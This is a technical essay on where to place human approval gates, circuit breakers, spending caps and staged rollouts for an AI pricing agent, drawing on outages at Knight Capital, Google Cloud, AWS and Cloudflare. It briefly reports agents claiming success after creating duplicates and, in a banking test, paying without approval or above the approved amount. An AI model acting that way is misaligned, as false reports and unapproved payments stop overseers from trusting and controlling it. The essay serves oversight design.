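A team can test both duties by running the same case twice from the same starting data, approving it once and rejecting it once. Like Deng and colleagues, the team should use a copy of the system in which stand-ins for the mail, payment and supplier services record every request. Before each run, the team lists what should change. After the approval or rejection, it waits for all subscribers, retries and scheduled jobs to finish, then compares the data and the recorded requests with the list.

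The same set-up can test the other faults. For the deposit at S4, the cases would include these:

| What happens at the gate | What the team should find afterwards |
|---|---|
| Someone approves the deposit | One deposit of the approved amount |
| Someone rejects it | No deposit, and the order cancelled |
| One reply approves the deposit and rejects the emails | One deposit and no emails |
| Nobody answers, or someone approves after the deadline | No deposit, and the order cancelled |
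| The supplier's price changes, then someone approves the old request | No deposit, and a new request |
| Someone approves, and the software restarts before paying | One deposit |
| The same approval arrives twice | One deposit |

A log isn't a reliable substitute for this comparison. CrewAI had a record of every approval it failed to carry out, and in Li's tests, agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had created a duplicate. *Beyond Approved Actions* describes a system that automates a similar comparison for each database change. The system makes the change provisionally, lists everything that was altered, and cancels the whole change if the list differs from what the application approved. This works only where the system can observe or block every route to a lasting effect, so it would not detect a reaction in another team's system.

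Some faults depend on timing, so running each case once may not be enough. One of Joshi's tests of the stop function failed once in ten runs, and Joshi never found the cause. Joshi recommends 30 repetitions of the test that stops a run while an approval request is open. The restart and late-approval cases in the table should be repeated a similar number of times.

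## Circuit breakers and limits that stop a chain without waiting for a person

Circuit breakers and other automatic limits can stop a chain within seconds, while an approval gate has to wait for a person to respond. Engineers designed circuit breakers for services that stop responding, so the breakers need some changes before they can stop an agent whose harmful actions all succeed.

### How a circuit breaker works

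When a service stops answering, every program that calls it waits until a time limit runs out. If many calls wait at once, the calling programs can run out of memory or connections and fail as well. A circuit breaker prevents this by refusing calls that are likely to fail. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, describes its three states:

- Closed: calls go through. The breaker counts failures, and a successful call sets the count back to zero.
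- Open: after a set number of failures, the breaker returns an error at once without contacting the service.
- Half-open: after a waiting time, the breaker lets a trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again and the waiting time starts over.

Suppose the retailer's payment system sends requests to a bank one at a time and waits up to ten seconds for each reply. Its breaker opens after five failures in a row and then waits 60 seconds before allowing a trial call. The bank stops answering at 10:00:00. Five requests time out, so the breaker opens at 10:00:50. The trial call at 10:01:50 fails at 10:02:00, and the breaker waits another 60 seconds. If the bank recovers at 10:10, the payment system has waited for 12 failed calls instead of the 60 it would have waited for without the breaker.

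Fowler's example also uses a threshold of five. Other breakers open when half of the recent calls fail, or use different thresholds for different errors. Fowler recommends letting staff open and close a breaker by hand.

The designer still has to decide what happens to the refused calls. Engineers at Slack put breakers in the program that coordinates the company's software tests and releases. These breakers postpone or drop requests to protect other services. Postponing works for a software test, but a false offer waiting in a queue will still reach customers later unless someone deletes it.

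### Actions that succeed and still do harm

A breaker that counts failures wouldn't stop the cartridge error, because every call succeeds. To stop harmful actions, a breaker has to measure the actions or their results, such as the average size of recent price changes or the value of the orders that follow.

The half-open state also doesn't suit a breaker that stops harmful actions. A trial call to the bank shows whether the bank's service is working again, but a successful trial price change doesn't show that the problem is fixed, because the catalogue accepted price changes all along. The breaker should therefore stay open until someone has found the cause.

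### Other automatic limits

Companies also limit harm by restricting how fast an agent acts, how much it spends, how far a fault can reach and how quickly a change spreads.

| Control | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Breaker on failures | Failed or slow calls | Harmful actions that succeed |
| Breaker on results | A total or average over many actions | A single bad action |
| Rate limit | Actions in a period | Errors that continue slowly |
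| Spending cap | Money spent or committed | Harm that isn't a payment, such as a false offer |
| Partition | Nothing, since it only restricts what one fault can reach | A fault in something that every part uses |
| Gradual rollout | Results in the first group | A fault that the first group doesn't trigger |

A common rate limit is a budget that refills, which engineers call a token bucket. Each action uses one unit, and new units arrive at a fixed rate until the budget is full. With a budget of 50 and 30 new units an hour, the agent can make at most 50 + 30t price changes in t hours. That limits it to 80 changes in the first hour, but it could still make 1,490 wrong ones over a 48-hour weekend. *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026) recommends such limits for every write an agent makes. The "token" in the title is an access credential. Malhotra, who works at Anthropic, would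 also monitor the combined total, which might reveal the slow error over the weekend.

A spending cap has to count payments that are still under way. Suppose the retailer allows €10,000 of deposits a week and has paid €8,000. Five requests of €1,500 arrive together. If the software adds each one only to completed payments, it gets a total of €9,500 every time and approves all five, which brings the week's deposits to €15,500.

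Partitions are also called bulkheads, after the watertight walls in a ship. The retailer could give the agent a separate credential for each product group, so that a faulty run on printer supplies couldn't change the price of furniture. This wouldn't help against a wrong exchange rate, because every group uses the same rate.

Gradual rollout exposes a small group to a change first. If a fault affects a share f of cases and the first group contains n of them, the chance that the group includes at least one affected case is

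1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Suppose a new version of the agent mishandles multi-packs, which make up 2% of the products. A trial on 50 products has a 64% chance of including at least one multi-pack, and a trial on 200 has a 98% chance. The trial also needs a measure that would reveal the error, such as profit per order. If the retailer watched only sales, selling ten cartridges for the price of one would look like a success.

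### Faster than a person can respond

In the exchange-rate error described earlier, the agent sets 2,000 prices 5% too low. Suppose it writes 100 prices a minute, and each wrong price costs the retailer €4 on average. If an employee stops the agent after 15 minutes, it has already written 1,500 wrong prices, at a cost of €6,000.

A breaker could instead open when the average of the last 100 changes falls below −3%. If the earlier changes averaged zero, it would open after 61 wrong prices, which would cost €244. The breaker detects the error because all the changes are wrong in the same direction.

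Even so, 61 wrong prices get through, and any emails they trigger go out before the breaker opens. A company can make the limit stricter, but then ordinary variation trips the breaker more often. A breaker with a 1% chance of tripping falsely in any hour would do so about once every four days, and employees might soon restart it out of habit.

The cartridge error wouldn't trip this breaker, because a single fall of 88% lowers the average of 100 changes by less than one percentage point. Rate limits don't help either, since the agent needs only one write. Malhotra's division of work accounts for this by giving agents the operations whose mistakes are obvious and easy to correct. People keep control of actions whose effects are hard to notice and of "break-glass" actions, which use special emergency rights.

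### When a breaker makes things worse

Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, objects in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (2022) that breakers can turn a partial failure into a complete one. His example is a database split into three parts by the first letter of a name (A–H, I–R and S–Z). A convention for people called Aaron overloads the A–H part, while the other two keep working.

Suppose a breaker opens when half of all calls fail. If A–H receives a third of the calls and all of them fail, the breaker stays closed and does nothing. If A–H receives 60% of the calls, the breaker opens and also blocks the 40% that would have succeeded. To do better, it would have to predict whether a call with particular parameters will work, and the calling program usually has no information about how the database is divided. *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (Brooker, 2022),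 a follow-up post, mentions a suggestion from readers that a breaker should stop only retries and let first attempts through. That could relieve an overloaded service, but it wouldn't stop the retailer's wrong prices, which all go out on first attempts.

The retailer would face Brooker's problem if one supplier sent faulty notices. A breaker on all price changes would stop the correct updates from every other supplier. It could also block the repair, because restoring 61 old prices requires 61 more writes. The retailer should therefore have a separate breaker for each supplier and let cancellations and restored prices through under their own limit.

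### A person decides on the restart

A company can combine the two kinds of control by letting software stop the chain and a person restart it. The stop then needs no human attention, and the person answers one question about a whole run instead of thousands about single actions. For the exchange-rate error, the employee would need to know:

- which limit the run passed, by how much, and what the usual value is
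- which of the 61 price changes have already led to emails, orders or sales, and how long the retailer can still cancel each order
- what is waiting, including the 1,939 unwritten prices and any queued emails
- what caused the error, and what shows that someone has corrected it

The employee could then discard the waiting prices, restore the old ones and let the agent process 20 products with the right exchange rate. The breaker is half-open during this trial, and a person checks the results. If nobody answers, the breaker should stay open and the system should clean up as it would after an unanswered approval request.

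A stop can also be a mistake, and lifting it doesn't necessarily restore the service. On 19 May 2026, an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended the account of Railway, the hosting company involved in the PocketOS deletion. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in *Incident Report*, put the start at 22:20 UTC, but their timeline shows alarms at 22:10 and a diagnosis at 22:19, so the suspension probably began earlier. Google restored access at 22:29, but the outage lasted about eight hours because Railway had to recover its disks, servers and network connections separately.

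The stop also spread beyond Google. Railway's servers elsewhere kept running but became unreachable when stored routing information expired, because the system that renewed it ran on Google Cloud. During the recovery, Railway paused new deployments and then released the backlog gradually. The burst of repeated requests still triggered a rate limit at GitHub, which temporarily blocked logins and builds. Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ (2026) reported on it, so the case is weak evidence of how often automatic stops go wrong.

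### Three questions about an incident

After a large failure, people often say that someone should have approved the change. Three questions help to judge whether a gate would have worked:

1. Could a person have known that something was wrong before the harm occurred?
2. Was there time to act?
3. What would the person have looked at when deciding?

Four well-documented incidents lead to different answers. In each one, a small fault or an ordinary change set off automatic reactions that did far more damage, though none of the incidents began with an AI agent.

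### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a large American stockbroker whose order router divided customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the failure to a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the part that counted completed shares. After that, Power Peg could no longer stop when an order was complete, but Knight did not retest it.

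On 27 July 2012, Knight began installing code in stages for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. The code reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg. When the programme began on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders to the exchanges.

The router produced more than 4 million trades from 212 small customer orders in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million. Nobody could have reviewed the trades individually, because one person spending two minutes on each would have needed more than 130,000 hours.

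Knight could have caught the problem before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent employees 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them. A better opportunity came earlier, when the technician installed the code. A second technician with a list of the software version on each server could have noticed within a minute that one server was missing the new code. The SEC also concludes that a simple double-check could have prevented the incident.

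The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million position limit, but no software connected that limit to Knight's router. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion it had sold short, so its position grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within a second, though orders already at the exchanges could still have gone through. Managers saw the account growing, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limit, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

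Comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have been even better, because this needs no estimated threshold. If a customer orders 100 shares, the router should never buy 101. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete but didn't pass this on to the router.

The employees then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, but this made those servers run Power Peg too and increased the damage. An approval request for this step would probably have described it as a return to the previous version, which sounds safe.

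Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control such risks. Knight also agreed to have an independent consultant review its release procedures, its incident response, and the automatic link between its capital limits and its orders. The SEC criticized Knight for reacting too narrowly to earlier errors. In October 2011, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on test data, and it fixed that system without considering whether other systems could also send wrong orders.

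### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google checks every request to its cloud services against rules on permissions and quotas. On 29 May 2025, it added new quota checks to Service Control, the program that does this. It introduced the code region by region, but this didn't reveal a fault in the new code, because the faulty part would run only after a certain kind of policy change.

That change came on 12 June at about 10:45 Pacific time and mistakenly contained blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers were investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. Their "red button", a prepared switch that turned off the faulty checks, was ready to use after about 25 minutes and active everywhere after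 40.

Even this response was too slow to stop a change that spread in seconds. A person could have intervened only before the policy change or during the two weeks after the code release. A policy reviewer might have noticed the blank fields, but couldn't have told from the policy that they could crash the program. A code reviewer might have noticed that the code didn't handle missing values. An automatic test with a blank policy would have been more reliable than either review.

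When Service Control restarted in some larger regions, so many copies started at once that they overloaded the database they all read from. Google had to slow the restart, and full recovery in one region took up to two hours and 40 minutes. The outage also disabled Google's public status service, so the first notice to customers appeared about an hour after the crashes began.

Google froze changes to Service Control and manual policy updates after the recovery. It promised to spread such data gradually, to keep new features off by default, and to let requests through if the quota check stops working. Letting them through makes sense because blocking every request does more harm than skipping the quota check for a while. A gate on payments, however, should block the payment when the gate itself fails.

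### Amazon DynamoDB, October 2025

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs look up its addresses in DNS, the internet's address book. AWS maintains hundreds of thousands of DNS records for the service, so it updates them automatically. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan of addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so updates continue if one copy fails.

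AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two sound rules combined to remove every address for the service's main entry point in Northern Virginia:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one, and then got delayed.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan.
3. The delayed Enactor, relying on its old check, replaced the newer plan with its own.
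4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that plan because it was so old, and the addresses disappeared with it.

This happened at 11:48 p.m. on 19 October, and connections began to fail immediately. Engineers identified the cause 50 minutes later and had restored all the addresses by 2:25 a.m. They had to repair the record by hand, because the deletion also prevented the Enactors from applying any new plan.

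Requiring approval of the plans would not have helped, because each plan was correct when the Planner wrote it and a careful reviewer would have approved it. As with a stale approval, the error was relying on a check after circumstances had changed. The remedy is to repeat the check when the change is written to the record, or to have the software refuse any change that deletes the active plan or leaves the record empty.

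Other automatic reactions prolonged the disruption until the next afternoon. When DynamoDB returned, the system that manages AWS's physical servers tried to renew its connections to all of them at once. So many attempts were queued that they timed out before finishing and went back into the queue. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, which cleared the queue by 5:28 a.m.

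A protective control then did what Brooker warns about. AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, test the servers and remove any that seem unhealthy. New servers failed these tests because their network settings hadn't arrived yet, so the load balancers took working capacity out of service. Engineers turned off automatic removal at 9:36 a.m., which ended the connection errors. They turned it back on at 2:09 p.m., when the rest had recovered.

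AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It is also adding what is in effect a rate limit on how much capacity a load balancer may remove as a safety measure after failed tests.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors. It recognizes automated visitors with a machine-learning model that examines traits, called "features", listed in a file. A database query produces a new version of the file every five minutes, and the new version goes to all of Cloudflare's machines.

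At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed some permissions in that database. The change gave the query access to a second set of tables, and it returned duplicate entries. The software that read the file accepted at most 200 features and crashed when the new file exceeded that number. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the file doubled, but gives the normal number of features as about 60, which would have to more than triple to pass 200.

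The limit was meant to control memory use, and it did detect a problem. The harm came from how the software responded. If it had rejected the new file and kept the old one, Cloudflare would have recognized bots somewhat less accurately. Instead, visitors to many websites saw error pages.

The first errors in customer traffic appeared 23 minutes after the permission change, so someone could have reversed it in time. But a reviewer would have seen a sensible change that made existing access rights more explicit. To reject it, they would have had to know that a query elsewhere in the company relied on the old behaviour. A reviewer of the feature file would have had better evidence, because comparing it with the previous version would have shown the duplicates. But they would have had to approve 288 files a day, so software should do the comparison.

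Engineers responded within minutes but took a long time to find the cause. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and they began investigating at 11:32. The database update was only partly complete, so some new files were good and others bad, and the network kept recovering and failing. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's separately hosted status page went down by coincidence. They stopped the distribution of new files at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

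Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that software releases already went to employees first and then to growing shares of customers, and were rolled back automatically if something went wrong. Configuration changes skipped these stages and reached the whole network in seconds. On 5 December, another such change caused an outage of about 25 minutes for 28% of the applications behind the network. In both cases Cloudflare was moving fast to keep ahead of attackers, and a gradual rollout leaves some customers unprotected for longer.

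By May 2026, Cloudflare had built a system that releases most internal configuration changes in stages, monitors the results and reverses a bad change automatically. Its software now falls back on the last working file. The company estimates that the November change would affect only a small percentage of traffic today. It also divided some services into separate copies for different customer groups, and updates the copy for free customers first.

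Cloudflare's security controls kept employees from the tools they needed during the outages. The company has since built backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using it in April 2026. A company that relies on a person to reset a breaker also needs backup access, because the approval screen may depend on the system that has stopped.

### The danger of hindsight

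With the causes known, it is possible to estimate where each control would have acted.

| Incident | Approval before release | Gradual rollout | Automatic limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Probably effective, with a list of versions on all eight servers | Used, but the new programme began only after the last stage | Effective within seconds, if connected to the router |
| Google Cloud | Doubtful, because the policy gave no sign of the fault in the code | Used for the code without success, but would have confined the bad policy data | Effective as a check that rejected blank fields |
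| DynamoDB | Ineffective, because every plan was correct | Of little use, because the fault depended on rare timing | Effective as a ban on empty records |
| Cloudflare | Doubtful for the permissions, and impractical for the files | Effective for the files | Effective, if the software had kept the old file |

These estimates favour automatic limits partly because it is easy to invent the right limit once the fault is known. The day before the AWS fault, hundreds of other rules might have seemed as useful as a ban on empty records. Hindsight favours approval too, since a list of versions seems the obvious thing to show Knight's reviewer only because we know that the missing version caused the loss.

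Google states that its staging tests would have caught the error if a feature flag, a switch for turning on new code gradually, had protected the new checks. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, asks in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) how Google can know this, since the fault didn't appear in live use for two weeks. Hochstein also objects that such statements suggest carelessness without explaining why the engineers' decisions made sense at the time. Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, is harsher and treats the rollout as the most embarrassing part, but also points out that the fault depended on data the gradual release never included, so releasing the code more slowly wouldn't have been enough.

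Each remedy can also create new faults. Hochstein asks whether spreading quota data gradually might one day cause an outage because regions disagree about the quotas. He has long suspected that most major incidents in reliable systems involve either an attempt to fix a smaller problem or a component meant to improve reliability. Knight's removal of the new code, the redundant Enactors and the automatic removal of servers at AWS all fit this pattern. But four incidents can't confirm it, particularly as reports on large outages leave out the times when a limit worked.

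A company that plants known errors to measure its reviewers' catch rate can also use them to reduce the effect of hindsight. Among them, it could include a change like Cloudflare's permission change, shown as it would have looked before the outage. To test a breaker, the company could replay several months of normal activity along with a variety of simulated faults, then measure how much harm occurs before the breaker opens and how often it would have stopped legitimate work.

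## The placements compared on one workflow

The best placement depends on how often the agent is wrong, what each kind of error costs and how many errors the reviewers catch. The retailer's price agent shows how these quantities interact. All the figures in this calculation are illustrative:

- The agent handles 200 supplier notices a day, and each one changes one price on the website.
- Of these notices, 20 lead to a mailing and 10 to a deposit.
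- The agent gets 2% of prices wrong, and wrong prices are as likely as correct ones to lead to a mailing or a deposit.
- A wrong price costs €150 on the website, €2,000 in a mailing and €5,000 in a deposit.
- A review costs €2.

Without any gate, the website loses 200 × 0.02 × €150 = €600 a day. Wrong mailings cost another €800 and wrong deposits €1,000, for a total of €2,400.

### The daily cost of each placement

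A gate adds the cost of its reviews and removes part of the losses it covers. If reviewers catch a share k of the errors they see, then

daily cost = €2 × reviews + (1 − k) × covered losses + uncovered losses.

| Placement | Reviews a day | Cost of reviews | Website losses | Email and deposit losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | €0 | €600 | €1,800 | €2,400 |
| Before the emails and the deposit, k = 90% | 30 | €60 | €600 | €180 | €840 |
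| Before the first write, k = 90% | 200 | €400 | €60 | €180 | €640 |
| Before the first write, k = 60% | 200 | €400 | €240 | €720 | €1,360 |
| Every step, k = 90% overall | 800 | €1,600 | €60 | €180 | €1,840 |
| At the end, k = 90% | 200 | €400 | €60 or more | €1,800 | €2,260 or more |

With equally good reviewers, the gate before the first write is €200 cheaper than the two effect gates. Its reviews cost €340 more, but it avoids €540 of website losses that the effect gates can't prevent.

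The reviewers may not be equally good, though. The person at the first write has to judge 200 mostly harmless changes a day, while the people at the effects judge 30 finished emails and deposits. If the effect gates catch 90%, the two designs cost the same when

€400 + (1 − k) × €2,400 = €840,

which gives k = 82%. Below that catch rate at the first write, the effect gates are cheaper. The break-even rate rises to 85% if wrong prices are twice as likely as correct ones to lead to emails and deposits. This is plausible, because a misread price often looks like a large discount.

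The effect gates also compare better when the agent is more reliable. With a 90% catch rate everywhere, they are the cheaper design if the agent gets fewer than about 1.3% of prices wrong, because most of the 200 reviews then find no errors. The effect gates would still save money until the error rate fell below 0.07%, or about one price in 1,350.

Reviewing all four of the agent's steps costs €1,600 in labour alone, so it would cost more than either design even if the reviewers caught every error. It would also take almost 27 hours of reviewing a day at two minutes per request. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that, by the industry's own evidence, approval of each action is "already showing strain". Software can do some of this checking instead. *Sherlock* (2025) identifies the steps of a workflow where errors are most likely and attaches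 automatic checks only there, which lowered the cost of checking by 26% compared with another search method. In the retailer's chain, the obvious place for such a check is right after the product match at a2, where a program could compare the pack sizes.

A review at the end does not reduce the €1,800 of email and deposit losses. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls a request that arrives after an irreversible action "notification rather than control". Even for the website, the review saves money only if it recovers at least 74% of the €150 loss from each error it finds, which is unlikely if customers have been buying at the wrong price all day.

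Final checks also reveal little about where an error began. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, proves that if an inspector learns only whether the finished product passed, the evidence about an early step shrinks exponentially with the number of later steps. In one example with 50 production stages and 10,000 test items, final results can identify faults only in about the last 47 stages. This is a weaker objection to final review in the retailer's chain than in long agent runs, because the chain is much shorter and a reviewer can read its logs.

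### Adding a threshold

Suppose the retailer puts a threshold gate on price changes of more than 20%. Three of the day's four wrong prices exceed that limit, and so do 10% of the correct ones. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a similar arrangement, in which a cheap automatic screen passes doubtful work to a more expensive reviewer. If π is the share of wrong items, r the share of those that the screen passes on and f the share of correct items it passes on by mistake, the reviewer receives

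πr + (1 − π)f

of all items, and a share π(1 − r) is wrong but never reaches the reviewer. For the retailer, the first figure is 11.3%, or about 23 reviews a day, and the second is one wrong price a day.

The total depends on whether that one price triggers emails or orders. If the errors below the limit are too small to trigger either, the threshold gate costs about €420 a day with a 90% catch rate, less than any placement in the table. If they trigger emails and orders as often as larger errors do, it costs about €825, and the limit would have to select at least 84% of the wrong prices to cost less than a review of every write. A company should therefore test its limit on past errors.

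*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a policy that combines a threshold with effect gates. The agent may make updates below a certain value by itself when the instruction comes from a trusted source, but a person must approve every order, payment and deletion because these actions are irreversible. The paper recommends setting the thresholds by the ratio of harm to review cost.

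The same combination works well for the retailer. With a 20% limit on price changes and gates before all emails and deposits, people review about 53 items a day. The total cost is between €320 and €480, with the higher figure if the effect reviewers miss every error that the first reviewer missed. This is usually the cheapest design in the example, because people review few small changes but see every email and deposit before it goes out. The threshold gate alone, at about €420, is cheaper only if small errors trigger no emails or orders and the effect reviewers catch less than a third of the errors that the first reviewer missed.

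A threshold can fail if earlier steps influence the number it tests. Kurady and colleagues give the example of an insurer that requires extra review when an application has three or more exceptions to its guidelines. The first step finds four. Later steps merge one with another record, remove one as a duplicate and dismiss one as immaterial, so only one remains and nobody reviews the application. Each decision is defensible and within that step's authority. The retailer's software should therefore calculate the price change from the supplier's notice and the last approved price, and not accept a percentage from the agent.

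### Approving the plan

Plan approval works poorly for the calculation because the retailer's agent follows the same plan for every notice: read, match, compute, write. A reviewer could approve that plan 200 times a day without preventing any wrong matches, and would achieve as much by approving it carefully once, when the retailer sets up the agent.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people worked with an agent on everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. The plan received the highest quality rating in 717 cases, but 235 of these (33%) ended with a wrong result. In almost half of these failures, the type of action was right but a value in it was wrong, much like the retailer's cartridge error. Current models would fail less often. On some tasks, participants' edits made a good initial plan worse.

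People also tend to read plans quickly. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners who use coding agents. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or let the plans through, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. They often did so because they could reverse the work or expected to inspect the result. That is reasonable for unreleased code, but the retailer can't take back an email after sending it. One plan failed because of a network restriction mentioned only in another team's wiki, so even a careful reader of the plan would have missed it.

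Felder and colleagues then built a tool that separates a plan's assumptions, decisions and tests so that users can question each one. In a study, 16 developers reported more control than with ordinary plans but spent longer reviewing. The extra time makes sense for an unusual task, such as a yearly overhaul of the whole price list, where a misunderstanding could affect thousands of products.

### A day when every price is wrong

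Figures for an average day don't show the risk of a shared error. Suppose the service that forwards suppliers' notices changes its file format, and the agent reads the wrong column all day, so all 200 prices are wrong. If nobody reviews the emails and deposits, the errors in them cost 20 × €2,000 + 10 × €5,000 = €90,000, and the errors on the website cost another €30,000.

A circuit breaker that monitors the prices and trips after 20 notices limits the email and deposit losses to about €9,000 if these effects are spread evenly over the day. The table includes the website losses but leaves out the reviews.

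| Gates, with a 90% catch rate | Loss without a breaker | Loss with a breaker |
|---|---|---|
| None | €120,000 | €12,000 |
| Before the emails and the deposit | €39,000 | €3,900 |
| Before the first write | €12,000 | €1,200 |

If such a day happens once every 250 working days, the breaker saves about €430 per working day without gates and €43 with a gate before the first write. The actual loss could be larger, because misread prices would probably trigger more than the usual 20 mailings.

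The table also assumes that a reviewer has the same 90% chance of catching each error. In practice, a reviewer who had just rejected several odd prices would probably stop the agent. But if the wrong column contained plausible prices, such as last year's, the reviewer might approve nearly all of them.

Rejections can also trip the breaker. Suppose it opens when a reviewer rejects three of any five consecutive requests. If reviewers never rejected a correct price, a gate before the first write would reach that limit by chance about once in 140 ordinary days. On the bad day, it would reach the limit after three or four notices. The effect gates receive a request for only about one notice in seven, so their reviewers would reach the third rejection after about 22 notices.

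A breaker limits losses far better when it detects them quickly. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents responding to the same rise in a supplier's price. Each agent could spend up to $50,000 per order, and the company could tolerate a total loss of $250,000. Every order stayed within its limit, yet the total loss exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times that amount. With a breaker that reacted to losses, the total was 1.03 times the tolerance when the breaker detected them immediately and 2.2 times when it detected them late. For the retailer, every 20 additional notices before the breaker trips cost another €9,000 in emails and deposits.

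Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose a shared budget instead. Before each action, software reserves part of the budget for the loss that would probably remain after any recovery, and refuses the action if the total would exceed the limit. This kept all 300 runs within the tolerance, but 59% of runs exceeded it when the shared event also made losses harder to recover than the software had assumed. A budget would protect the retailer against a sudden surge of orders, but it wouldn't prevent the failure described here, because the number of emails and deposits is normal and only the prices are wrong.

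### How each placement fails

A gate before the first write can fail even if the reviewer judges the write correctly. Zhang and colleagues describe an approved change to an invoice's status that triggers a hidden database rule, which creates a notification nobody approved. Their system compares actual changes with approved ones. On 206 public business tasks, it blocked every incorrect change they tested and let all the correct runs through.

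An effect gate fails if the agent can cause the effect without going through the gate. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking tasks, agents had to request approval through a queue before certain payments. In an audit of nine tasks, three models carried out 31 actions without prior approval, and one of them carried out five actions above the approved amount. In one run, an agent with approval for $43,650 transferred $51,800 after seeing that its revised request was still pending. The bank's software would have prevented this if it had refused any payment without a matching approval.

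| Placement | What it catches | Typical failure | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Misunderstood instructions and unsuitable methods | The plan is sound, but the agent later uses a wrong value or departs from it | Long or unusual tasks, especially if the software can run only the approved plan |
| Every step | Errors soon after they arise | Reviewers approve out of habit, or work piles up | Short, rare runs with high stakes or an untested agent |
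| Before the first write | Wrong values before they reach any other system | The reviewer doesn't know what the write will set off | Error-prone agents, attentive reviewers and subscribers that can preview their reactions |
| Before irreversible effects | Wrong emails and payments, whoever caused them | Reversible errors build up, or a new route avoids the gate | Reliable agents and many harmless writes |
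| Above a threshold | Large deviations | Small, split or shared errors stay below the limit | Harm that grows with something software can measure |
| At the end | Reversible errors and patterns across many runs | The email or payment has already gone out | Fully reversible work, and measuring the agent's error rate |

### A procedure for a real chain

A company can follow these steps in order. Several draw on guidance from IMDA, a Singapore government agency, in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

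1. List every irreversible effect the agent can cause, including effects through subscribers, scheduled jobs and credentials, and estimate the loss from a wrong one. Count an effect as reversible only if someone has practised reversing it.
2. Remove the effects the agent doesn't need by taking away the access. Turn clear requirements, such as a ban on selling below cost, into rules that software enforces, and delay effects that someone could still cancel.
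3. Put a gate directly before each remaining irreversible effect, and check that the gates form a cut. If another team can't build one, use an earlier step that every path to the effect has to cross. If no such step exists, the agent shouldn't be able to start the chain.
4. Calculate whether an earlier gate would also pay, using error rates from the agent's own logs. If the catch rate is unknown, work out the break-even rate first. A company that needs 40% can be fairly confident, while one that needs 95% should look for another control.
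5. Check that the reviewer will have the necessary evidence at that point and enough time to read it. If not, move the gate, improve the request or give the agent less to do.
6. Make the software block the action when nobody answers. IMDA also recommends this when an agent attempts a new kind of action that no approval policy covers. Then run the same cases with an approval and a rejection, and compare the actual effects.
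7. Add a breaker for errors that many actions share, and name the person who may restart the agent.
8. Start with few users and low-risk systems. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own employees, kept them away from critical systems and didn't let them connect to outside tool servers.
9. Measure the catch rate with planted errors. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action, but that rate alone can't show how many errors they miss. The test also needs enough cases. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors, the 95% interval runs from 79% to 96% and still includes the retailer's break-even rate of 82%. If they catch 180 of 200, it runs from 85% to 93%.
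10. Review the placement whenever the chain or its figures change. IMDA lists new models, modified tools, changes in the business, worse performance and new regulations as triggers. The retailer should add new subscribers and new supplier file formats. It should also recalculate if the agent's error rate falls below 1.3%, if the catch rate at the first write falls below 82%, or if the number of mailings rises sharply.
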